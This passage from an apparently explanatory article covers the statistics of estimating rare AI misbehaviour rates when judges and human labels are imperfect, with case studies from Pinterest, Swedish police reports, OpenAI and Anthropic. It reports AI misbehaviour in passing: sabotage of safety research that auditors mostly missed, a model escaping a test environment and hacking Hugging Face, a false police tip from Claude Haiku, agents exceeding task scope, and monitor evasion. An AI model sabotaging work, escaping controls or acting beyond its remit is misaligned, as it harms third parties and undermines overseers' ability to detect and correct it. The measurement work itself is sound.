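Here $n$ is the number of outputs that the judge alone has labelled, and the calibration set contains $n_0$ negatives and $n_1$ positives. The first term is zero for the safety team, because the screen runs on every transcript in the month. The third term is small because it is multiplied by $p^2$. With only ten known positives, uncertainty about recall would add a relative standard error of about 16%.

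The false positive rate is hard to estimate precisely enough. The team would need about 12 million labelled negatives to reduce its standard error to 20% of the true rate of positives, or 0.2 in 10,000. Dividing by $r-f\approx0.795$ magnifies the error, so a 20% standard error in the *corrected* rate would take about 19 million, but the month contains fewer than 10 million. These figures assume an endless supply of negatives. If the team sampled the month's negatives without repeating any, it would need about 6.6 million for the corrected rate, or two-thirds of the total. Counting positives in a simple random sample would give the same precision with only 250,000 labels.

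The correction is so imprecise because it finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. The screen flags 50,000 transcripts, and the team must subtract the 49,200 false flags to find the 800 real ones. If the team's estimate of the false flags is 1% too low, the corrected total rises by about 620, more than half of the true total.

With 5,000 labelled negatives, the standard error would be about twelve times the true rate, and the corrected rate would be zero or negative about half the time. Lee and colleagues work with much more common outcomes. In one of their examples, the judge approves 30% of answers, and about 200 calibration labels make the 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Ten percentage points is a thousand times the team's true rate.

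Impossible corrected rates also occur in real audits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. On the film data set MovieLens, the judge's specificity (one minus its false positive rate) was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge with a recall of about 0.2 that monitored transaction agents in production. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction cannot help in that case, because $m=0$ makes the numerator zero or negative whatever the recall.

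Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the invented screen it is 98% of the measured rate, so the team needs the correction but cannot collect enough labels to make it work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a constrained likelihood, and can let them differ between groups of outputs. The constraints help only if they are tight enough. If the team knew only that the screen's false positive rate lay between 0.4% and 0.5%, the true rate could be anything from 0 to about 12.6 in 10,000.

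### Machine labels everywhere, human labels on a sample

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating $r$ and $f$ separately. A machine labels everything, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two sets of labels in the sample corrects the machine's total. With a weight $\lambda$ for the machine's labels, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\bar y_n+\lambda\,(\bar s_N-\bar s_n),$$

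where $\bar y_n$ is the share of the sample that people mark positive, $\bar s_n$ is the share of the sample that the machine marks positive, and $\bar s_N$ is the machine's share in the whole population. The original method uses $\lambda=1$. It is unbiased however bad the machine is, because the sample contains a random selection of the machine's mistakes.

An unbiased estimate can still have a large error. A random sample of 5,000 transcripts contains about 25 that the screen flagged. If a sample contains 20 flagged transcripts and no positives, the estimate is 0.5% − 0.4% = 0.1%, ten times the true rate. If it contains 30 flagged transcripts and no positives, the estimate is −0.1%. The relative standard error is about 990%, seven times what it would be if the screen were ignored.

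A smaller weight fixes this. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that with the best weight the method never has a larger variance than human labels alone. When the machine has labelled a very large population, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between machine and human labels. For rare positives this is roughly

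$$\rho^2\approx\text{recall}\times\text{precision}.$$

The invented screen has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.016, so $\rho^2$ is about 1.3%. Under the matching rule for planning a study in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by about $\rho^2$, so the team would save roughly 1 label in 80. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator could do better with the same random sample and the same yes-or-no machine labels.

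Yet the same screen cuts the variance almost fourfold when the team uses it to allocate labels between flagged and unflagged transcripts. The variance has two sources. A random sample may contain a few too many or too few flagged transcripts, and it may contain an unusual number of positives among the flagged or the unflagged ones. Prediction-powered inference removes the first source, because the team knows exactly how many transcripts the screen flagged, but that source accounts for only 1.3% of the variance. A flagged transcript still has a 98.4% chance of being negative, and only a person can determine whether it is. Allocating more labels to flagged transcripts reduces the variance from the second source, because people then read many more of the transcripts whose labels are most uncertain.

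A better machine labeller helps both methods, but a gap between them remains. The table compares the invented screen with a better judge, also invented, that has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 negatives. Each row uses 5,000 human labels. The row for the Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that all 5,000 are negatives and that the team already knows recall exactly.

| Method | Relative standard error, screen | Relative standard error, better judge |
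|---|---|---|
| Human labels on a random sample | 141.4% | 141.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1,240% | 149% |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda=1$ | 990% | 145% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best $\lambda$ | 140.5% | 104% |
| Machine labels used to allocate human labels | 72% | 33% |

If the team samples flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, a correction based on the same flag doesn't improve the estimate further, because the flag is constant within each group. A correction based on graded scores can still help a little. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* found that, on three sets of human preference judgements and one of cited answers, the best fixed linear correction reduced mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5% after stratification into ten score bins.

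Dorner and colleagues also derive a limit for new and highly capable models. If the judge agrees with the true grades less often than the evaluated model earns a passing grade, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The invented case meets this condition, since the screen is right 99.5% of the time and the system behaves safely 99.99% of the time. In the paper's experiments on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, a judge saved more than half the labels only when a strong model graded a much weaker one. The paper also shows that a judge can agree with people almost always and still save no labels. The limit applies to uniform sampling, so it does not rule out the gains from choosing which transcripts to label.

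The team also has to obtain the best weight. If it estimates the weight from 5,000 random labels, 61% of such samples will contain no positives. The estimated weight is then zero, and so is the estimated rate, as it would be without the screen. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses the effect of estimating the weight when labels are normally distributed. If the machine's predictions are uncorrelated with the truth, estimating the weight makes the result strictly worse than using human labels alone. If they are correlated, the result improves only above a minimum sample size.

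*Active statistical inference* combines prediction-powered inference with a choice of which items to label. The method in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) labels more of the items the model is uncertain about, and mixes in some uniform sampling so that every item can be selected. Poor uncertainty scores can make the estimate less precise than uniform sampling would, so *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a compromise between uniform and uncertainty-based sampling that depends on the quality of the scores. Rare events remain difficult, and *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops another method of this kind, reports severe undercoverage on its rare-event data set, meaning that the confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should.

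### Calibration on last month's transcripts

Calibrating the screen once and reusing the result every month would be convenient. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, divide this procedure into two phases. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from a base data set, and the researcher estimates how classifier scores and true labels are related in that data set. In the extrapolation phase, the researcher runs the classifier on a new data set and assumes that some part of that relationship has stayed the same.

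The team could assume that the *calibration curve* is stable, meaning that a transcript with a given score is as likely to be positive as before. Or it could assume that the *class-conditional densities* are stable, meaning that positives still receive the same mix of scores, and so do negatives. For a yes-or-no screen, the first assumption keeps constant the share of positives among flagged transcripts and the share among unflagged ones. The second keeps recall and the false positive rate constant, which the Rogan-Gladen correction also assumes. Suppose the team measured all four numbers perfectly last month and labels nothing this month.

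| Change since last month | True positives | Estimate, stable calibration curve | Estimate, stable recall and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm doubles, and the screen works as before | 2,000 | 1,013 | 2,000 |
| False flags rise by 2% | 1,000 | 1,016 | 2,238 |

The first method's estimate barely changes when harm doubles. The second method's estimate doubles when the screen's errors change slightly, even though harm has not changed. If false flags had fallen by 2% instead, the second estimate would have been negative. Wu and Resnick describe this pattern generally, showing that assuming a stable calibration curve damps any change in the classifier's output, while assuming stable class-conditional densities amplifies it. A more accurate classifier makes both methods less sensitive to a wrong assumption.

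The more plausible assumption depends on what caused the change. If users bring more requests of a risky kind, but each kind goes wrong as often as before, the calibration curve may be roughly stable, provided that transcripts with the same score are still of the same kinds. If an update makes the system misbehave more often but in the same recognisable ways, stable recall and a stable false positive rate are more plausible. With a new model, both assumptions may well be false.

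*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the two approaches on language-model judges. Without a shift, calibrating a continuous score gave confidence intervals nine times narrower than the Rogan-Gladen correction. When the researchers changed the share of positives in the calibration set to 30% or 70%, the continuous method's estimates were off by 14 percentage points, while the average bias of the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues also recommend the correction because it remains unbiased under their form of shift. Both results hold only if recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, and when harm is rare, even a small violation can cause a large error, as the last row of the table shows.

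Wu and Resnick applied their framework to comments on news topics. Crowdworkers labelled comments from August 2021, and the researchers then used Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, to estimate weekly toxicity through 2022. Their estimates were 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. A drift of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate hardly matters at those levels, but it is ten times the true rate of a behaviour that occurs 1 time in 10,000.

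### Errors that follow the content

The formulas so far use a single false positive rate for all negatives, which can be misleading because a labeller may flag some kinds of negatives far more often than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested language models as toxicity labellers on 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had already rated, of which 7.6% were toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models they tested flagged comments with "you" too often.

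This habit changes what a study would conclude. Replies deep in a thread address another person more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a 5% sample, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering made the false rise larger.

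The Rogan-Gladen correction made the trend worse, raising it to 2.02 points per level. It subtracts the same false positive rate at every depth, which leaves the slope unchanged, and then divides by $r-f$, which more than doubles the slope. Measuring overall agreement would not reveal the problem either. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller whose agreement with the crowd has a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 (1 is perfect) could still produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

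A safety team could make the same mistake if its judge were too quick to flag long transcripts or tool use. Apparent harm would then rise whenever customers used more tools. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating a labeller's error rates on a random subsample of the items it labels in production, because a validation set assembled for convenience may contain a different mix of easy and hard cases. Yue and Vance go further with Threadsafe, a method that uses the machine's scores to choose which comments people label and to predict the rest, then corrects the predictions with the human labels. In simulated audits, its intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels, and 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. However, 7.6% of the comments were toxic, so 1,000 labels included dozens of positives.

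### When readers disagree

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but labels can be less reliable when positives are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how people's judgement shifts when they seldom see a positive, so combining more readers' votes may not cancel the errors. The team's readers would face this problem, since they would read thousands of unflagged transcripts without seeing a harmful one. Telling them which transcripts the screen had flagged would add another bias. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. Mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the flags would avoid this second bias without extra labelling.

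Deliberate misbehaviour by an AI system is especially hard to label. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors read transcripts of AI systems doing safety research and judged how likely sabotage was. At a threshold of 50%, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones. If 1% of assignments involved sabotage and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of their flags would be correct. If 1 in 10,000 did, about 1 flag in 6,400 would be correct. At a threshold of 90%, the auditors flagged none of the 49 benign assignments, but only two of the 55 sabotaged ones. By the rule of three, the false positive rate at that threshold could still be as high as 6%.

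Those researchers at least knew which assignments contained sabotage. In deployment there may be no agreed answer to check against. Suppose a coding assistant passes a user's input to a database without checking it, which leaves a security hole. If its written reasoning includes a plan to exploit the hole, most readers will call the behaviour deliberate. Without that reasoning, the same code could be an ordinary mistake, so readers have to guess whether it was intended, and reasonable readers will disagree.

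More labels will not settle such cases. Suppose that, besides its 1,000 clear positives, the invented month contained 3,000 borderline transcripts, each of which half of all readers would call misaligned. If three people read every transcript independently, the count would depend on the rule for combining their votes:

| Rule | Transcripts counted as positive |
|---|---|
| All three readers agree that it is misaligned | 1,375 |
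| At least two agree | 2,500 |
| At least one thinks so | 3,625 |

Real labels show this effect. Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. The ratio was 2.39 when all of a comment's raters decided its label and 1.63 when only one did. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are usually close to the policy line and rarely harmless. They still count them as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

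A team can reduce the disagreement by counting actions instead of intentions. For example, it can check whether the system deleted a file it was told to leave alone. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, does this for part of its measurement. Software verifies some violations, and a language-model judge, which over-reports violations, assesses the rest. The benchmark presents the software-verified rate as a lower bound alongside the combined rate, and uses the Rogan-Gladen correction only to show how sensitive the result is to the judge's errors. A count of actions is easier to defend, but it leaves out deliberate misbehaviour that looks like a mistake from the actions alone.

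## Rates measured in running systems

Organisations that run large services have to estimate the rates of rare events despite labelling errors, and a few have published their methods. Pinterest's account is the most detailed.

### Pinterest's daily sample

For each of several policies, Pinterest estimates what share of a day's views went to posts that violate it. Dobi and colleagues explain how the company chooses which posts to label. Post $j$ gets a sampling weight

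$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views and $s_j$ is a risk score from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. Each draw selects post $j$ with probability $p_j=w_j/\sum_k w_k$. In production $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so doubling either a post's views or its risk score roughly doubles its chance of selection.

The constant $\varepsilon$ is a small floor that keeps every post eligible. Without it, posts with a score of zero could never be sampled, and no later correction could account for violations among them. Posts without a score yet get a stand-in, such as the day's median.

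Tens of millions of posts may receive views in a day, so the system makes a single pass over them. For each post, it draws a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes $-\ln(U_j)/w_j$, where $w_j$ is the post's weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest results. Posts with large weights tend to have small results, so they enter the sample more often.

The system then applies inverse-probability weighting. If $Y_i$ is 1 for a violating post and 0 for any other, the estimated share of views is

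$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i},$$

summed over the sampled posts. When $\nu=1$, the views cancel out of $C_i/p_i$, and each sampled post counts in proportion to $1/(s_i^{\gamma}+\varepsilon)$. As with a stratified sample, bad scores cost precision but do not bias the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores in a simulation, the 95% interval became up to 63% wider, while the bias stayed within 0.3% of the true rate.

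If a few posts carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on a handful of labels. Pinterest's dashboards track this with the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},\qquad a_i=\frac{C_i}{p_i}.$$

It equals the number of labels when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single post outweighs all the others. A team that wants to measure a new policy uses it in a four-step procedure:

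1. The team decides how small a weekly change it needs to detect and guesses the rate, $\theta_0$. From these it works out the half-width $h$ that the daily interval must have, which requires an ESS of about $1.96^2\,\theta_0/h^2$.
2. It starts with $\nu=1$ and $\gamma$ at 0 or 1, and sets $\varepsilon$ below the lowest score it has observed.
3. It runs both values of $\gamma$ for a few days with the full label budget, and records the ESS, the number of positives and the width of the interval.
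4. It raises $\gamma$ to find more positives, or lowers $\nu$ if a few posts have enormous numbers of views, while keeping the ESS above the requirement. It stops at the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough positives.

The paper's appendix tests different values of $\gamma$ on a simulated population of 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating, with 10,000 labels per sample.

| $\gamma$ | ESS as a share of labels | Interval width, relative to ignoring the score |
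|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.57 |

Using the risk score with $\gamma=1$ makes the interval about 46% narrower. Getting an interval that narrow without the score would take about 3.4 times as many labels. With $\gamma=4$, a fifth of the sampled posts are violations, compared with 0.5% when $\gamma=0$, but the interval is wider than if the system had ignored the score.

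The ESS is a poor guide to these results. It falls by more than half between $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$, so the formula in the first step would predict an interval about 50% wider, but the interval is actually 46% narrower. The formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the labels, and here the positives mostly have small weights. A team that strictly followed the fourth step could therefore reject the better design. The ESS is still useful as a warning that a few posts dominate, as they do at $\gamma=4$.

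The square-root rule for unlabelled items explains why $\gamma=2$ does best. In this simulation, the odds that a post violates the policy are proportional to $(s/(1-s))^{4.5}$. Their square root has an exponent of 2.25, so $\gamma=2$ is close to the ideal, while $\gamma=4$ is close to sampling in proportion to the probability. The best $\gamma$ depends on how the score relates to the true probability. If the score in the invented example exactly equalled each group's rate, $\gamma=0.5$ would reproduce Neyman allocation and $\gamma=1$ would do no better than random sampling.

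Pinterest has run the system daily for more than a year but keeps the absolute rates confidential. It reports that using the risk score raised the share of positives in the sample 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold for three policies. As the simulation shows, a higher share of positives does not guarantee a more precise estimate.

The changes that Pinterest can detect are a better guide to precision. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. By the paper's formula, that implies a daily relative standard error of about 3% to 4%. A simple random sample would need roughly 500 to 900 positives to match that, or 5 to 9 million labels at the invented rate of 1 in 10,000. Either violations of these policies are much more common than that or the risk scores are very good, but outsiders can't tell which without the absolute rates.

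Pinterest can afford so many labels because a language model produces them, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. People check a random part of each day's sample, but Pinterest normally doesn't correct the published series for the model's errors. According to Dobi and colleagues, day-to-day movements in the rate for many policies come less from sampling than from labelling decisions and changes in what people post about. When the rate jumps, the team therefore labels the same posts again and has experts read the positives that influenced the estimate most.

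### Hate crimes in Swedish police reports

The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention counts hate crimes among roughly 1.5 million police reports a year. Since 2020 its experts have read only the reports that police officers flagged as possible hate crimes. For 2022 they read about 4,800 and confirmed 2,695. Nobody knew how many hate crimes the police had failed to flag, just as a safety team that labels only flagged transcripts doesn't know how many dangerous ones were never flagged.

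Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, estimated the number of hate crimes in reports from 2022. They trained a text classifier on reports from 2007 to 2021 and ran it on every 2022 report. They then drew 200 of the 2022 reports with probability proportional to the classifier's score, and one of the three researchers read all 200. Inverse-probability weighting gave an estimate of 6,051 hate crimes, or 0.41% of reports, with a standard error of 548 and a 95% interval from 4,955 to 7,147. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 labelled reports to be as precise.

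By this estimate, the police had missed between 2,260 and 4,452 hate crimes and had flagged about 45% of the total.

Waldetoft and colleagues also tried a stratified sample of 100 reports that the classifier flagged and 100 that it did not. They found 60 hate crimes in the first group and none in the second, and estimated a total of 4,618. This estimate had the smallest standard error of any they tried, but only because the unflagged sample contained no hate crimes and so added nothing to the standard error. By the rule of three, the unflagged reports could still include more than 40,000 hate crimes. A *difference estimator*, which adds up the classifier's scores for the unflagged reports and corrects the total with the sampled labels, raised the estimate to 6,193 and the standard error to 1,220.

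Incitement against an ethnic group is a hate crime by definition, so it was used to test the designs against a known answer. The test population had 944 reports of this offence and 190,000 others. Over 10,000 repeated samples of 500 reports, the standard error of the estimated count was 600 for random sampling, 116 for stratified sampling and 102 for sampling by score. The stratified estimates fell into two clusters, depending on whether the sample of unflagged reports contained a positive. The score-based estimates had a single peak and a long right tail, which came from samples that included a positive with a very low score and therefore a very large weight.

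That tail is a reason to be cautious about the headline figure. If the classifier gives some kind of hate crime a score near zero, a sample of 200 will almost certainly miss it, and the interval won't be any wider to reflect this. An earlier version of the classifier performed poorly on hate crimes against the Sámi, an indigenous people, because it was trained on few examples. The person who labelled the 200 reports was also not one of the Council's experts. Even so, this is good evidence that a strong classifier and a few hundred labels can measure a rate of 0.4%, though the invented rate is about 40 times lower.

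### The rates OpenAI publishes

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

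For suicide, the message figure is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may "change materially" as its definitions and methods develop, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events. It explains that it has to accept some false positives for its detection system to achieve useful recall. But it does not disclose the sample size, any uncertainty intervals, who or what assigned the labels, or whether it subtracted the expected false positives. It also does not disclose whether anyone checked a random sample of the conversations that the system did not flag.

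A false positive rate of 0.01% would be enough to produce the whole message figure for psychosis or mania. The user figures may be even more sensitive to errors. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, a false positive rate of 0.001% per message would wrongly count about 0.1% of users who send 100 messages a week, more than the published 0.07%.

The post estimates that recent updates reduced the model's undesirable responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but it gives no absolute rate for real traffic before or after the updates.

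*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, measures what the models did and describes the method. The researchers took a uniform random sample of turns without filtering them first. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's own models, graded the last response in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of ChatGPT, deployed between August 2025 and March 2026.

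The rates cover only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, business customers on the Enterprise plan, conversations with attached files, software that calls the models directly, and the coding tool Codex. They therefore provide little information about long tasks in which a model acts on its own.

One of the behaviours was "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a pointless web search as though the search tool were a calculator. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 turns would contain about 70 cases, and the estimated rate would have a relative standard error of about 12%. When a machine labels the turns, sampling error is no longer the main difficulty, even without a screen.

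Labelling errors can still distort the results, since a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would double the measured rate of an equally rare behaviour. The paper defines its rates as the output of fixed grading procedures, which the researchers validated but which may be imperfect. It also compares forecasts made before release with rates measured afterwards, but the same graders labelled both, so the comparison cannot reveal a mistake they make consistently.

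Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had recent OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of them and graded the responses. The rates of misaligned behaviour were typically within a factor of three or four of those in real ChatGPT traffic. For the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. An outside auditor could use this method to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, but not to check whether a published rate had doubled.

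OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to SecurityBrief, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing it. These alert counts don't measure how often the agents misbehave.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

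*Who's in Charge?* gives the fullest account of an AI company using a screen to measure a rate. The researchers began with a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those in which the user had malicious aims and those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on scales from none to severe.

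The most common severe category was potential for reality distortion, found in 0.076% of all conversations. That is about 1,140 conversations, so the sampling error is about 6% either way. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%). They consider this a likely lower bound, because users may never return to the conversation to say what happened.

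These intervals cover only sampling error. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales each. Opus gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the 1,140 severe cases are only about 1% of the conversations Opus rated, so the whole figure could come from Opus wrongly rating 1% of all conversations as severe. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that low. Opus could also have confused neighbouring levels. It rated about 6,000 conversations as *moderate* for reality distortion, and if it had wrongly rated another 600 moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe cases would be mistakes. According to the paper, its results "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates".

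The researchers tested the screen by running both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They did not test it on the conversations it removed from the main sample. The screen removed 12% of the user-rated conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale, which gives it a recall of 88%. Its recall in ordinary traffic could be higher or lower, because user-rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. The screen removed 78% of them, compared with 93% of the main sample.

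A direct check of the screen would have been feasible, because a machine did the labelling. If the screen also missed 12% of the severe cases of reality distortion in the main sample, the 1.39 million conversations it removed would contain about 155 of them. A random 100,000 of those conversations would then include about 11. Checking them would have taken slightly fewer ratings than the 110,233 the study already needed. If Opus had rated none of them severe, the rule of three would have put the screen's recall above 96%, as judged by Opus.

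Having people check the labels is harder, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit what its researchers can read. In an earlier study of how people use Claude for emotional support, Anthropic likewise had people check only conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback.

The rate depends heavily on what people talk about. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. A shift from coding to personal advice would raise the overall rate even if Claude behaved as before.

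Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the subjects where they were most frequent. The increase could reflect changes in the models, in users' willingness to confide in them, or in which users leave ratings.

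### Weighted sampling and downsampling

Among these organisations, the ones that describe their designs differ mainly in what happens to the items that a screen or classifier considers harmless.

| Source | How items reached the labeller | Labeller | Random check of low-scoring or unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobi and colleagues | Weighted by views and risk score | Language model, with human checks | Yes, at a low sampling rate |
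| Waldetoft and colleagues | Weighted by classifier score | One of the researchers | Yes, at a low sampling rate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* | Uniform random sample | Language model | Not needed, as there was no screen |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Random sample, then a screen | Language model | Only on conversations that users had rated |

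None of the designs in the table estimates a rate by downsampling in the strict sense, because the labels don't exist yet when the sample is drawn. Pinterest and the Swedish researchers use weighted sampling instead. Anthropic's screen amounts to cut-off sampling, because the conversations it removes have no chance of being rated.

Waldetoft and colleagues used something close to downsampling to train the Swedish classifier. They combined 49,351 known hate crimes with a random 50,000 of the reports that no expert had read (about 1 in 400), which they treated as negatives. They also added 58,881 reports that experts had read and rejected. Many of these shared keywords with real hate crimes, so they were the kind of negative that Wang and colleagues recommend keeping.

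Training on so few of the ordinary reports inflates the classifier's scores, and Waldetoft and colleagues sampled with the uncorrected scores. This probably helped them, because sampling in proportion to the *true* probabilities would have gained them nothing. Inflated scores vary less, because inflation can raise a low probability 400-fold but can barely raise one that is already high.

The same would happen with the invented transcripts. A model trained on every positive and 1 in 400 negatives, with its intercept left uncorrected, would give flagged transcripts a score of about 0.87 and unflagged ones about 0.008. These scores differ by a factor of 109, while the true rates differ by a factor of 800. Sampling in proportion to the inflated scores would put 1,766 of the 5,000 labels on flagged transcripts, and the relative standard error would be 80% instead of 141%.

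## What incident logs can and cannot show

Many of the best-known cases of dangerous behaviour by AI systems came to light because somebody complained, a monitor raised an alert, or an investigator went looking. An incident log is a list of such cases, so it contains only positives that somebody noticed, and they were not found by random sampling.

### Noticed harm and actual harm

Let $N$ be the number of transcripts, $p$ the true rate, and $q$ the chance that somebody notices a positive and logs it. If the log contains no false entries, it will have $Npq$ entries on average, so

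$$\frac{\text{logged incidents}}{\text{transcripts}}\approx p\times q .$$

Suppose the invented company's log for last month holds 40 confirmed cases, or 4 per million transcripts. That count fits the true figure of 1,000 positives if people noticed 4% of them, but it fits 10,000 equally well if they noticed 0.4%, or 40 if they noticed every one. A longer log would measure the product $pq$ more precisely but would not separate the true rate $p$ from the fraction noticed $q$. In a logistic model, $\ln q$ shifts the intercept, just as an unknown sampling fraction does in a downsample. The log therefore gives the team only a lower bound on the rate, which is 40 positives for the month.

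Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. If next month's log has 80 entries, harm may have doubled, or people may have become twice as likely to notice it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Willison (2026), this prompted Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three similar incidents that had previously gone unnoticed, the earliest from April.

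Delays in finding incidents also make recent months look safer than they were. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that dated from January. A chart of incidents by month, drawn at the end of July, would have shown none for January.

Even the target of an incident may not notice it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Before October, an incident log kept by the police would have had no entry for it.

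A team could try to measure $q$ by planting harmful transcripts and counting how many its monitors and investigators notice. If they noticed 4 of 100, the estimate of $q$ would be 4%, and 40 logged cases would imply 1,000 positives. But the exact 95% interval for 4 out of 100 runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, so the total could be from about 400 to 3,600. The calculation also assumes that planted cases are as easy to notice as real ones, and it can't measure how often users complain, because a planted transcript harms no real user.

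### How much three incidents reveal

Setting $q$ aside, a handful of incidents is also a poor guide to how many to expect in future. If incidents arise independently at a steady average of $\mu$ per period, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly $k$ incidents is $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$. After three incidents, the exact 95% interval runs from the $\mu_L$ at which three or more would have had only a 2.5% chance to the $\mu_U$ at which three or fewer would have had only a 2.5% chance:

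$$1-e^{-\mu_L}\left(1+\mu_L+\frac{\mu_L^2}{2}\right)=0.025,\qquad e^{-\mu_U}\left(1+\mu_U+\frac{\mu_U^2}{2}+\frac{\mu_U^3}{6}\right)=0.025 .$$

The solutions are about 0.6 and 8.8, so the upper end of the range is 14 times the lower. Comparisons between periods are even less reliable. If a company logged three incidents in one quarter and six in the next, the increase would be weak evidence that the average had risen. With a constant average, nine incidents would split at least that unevenly in favour of the later quarter about one time in four.

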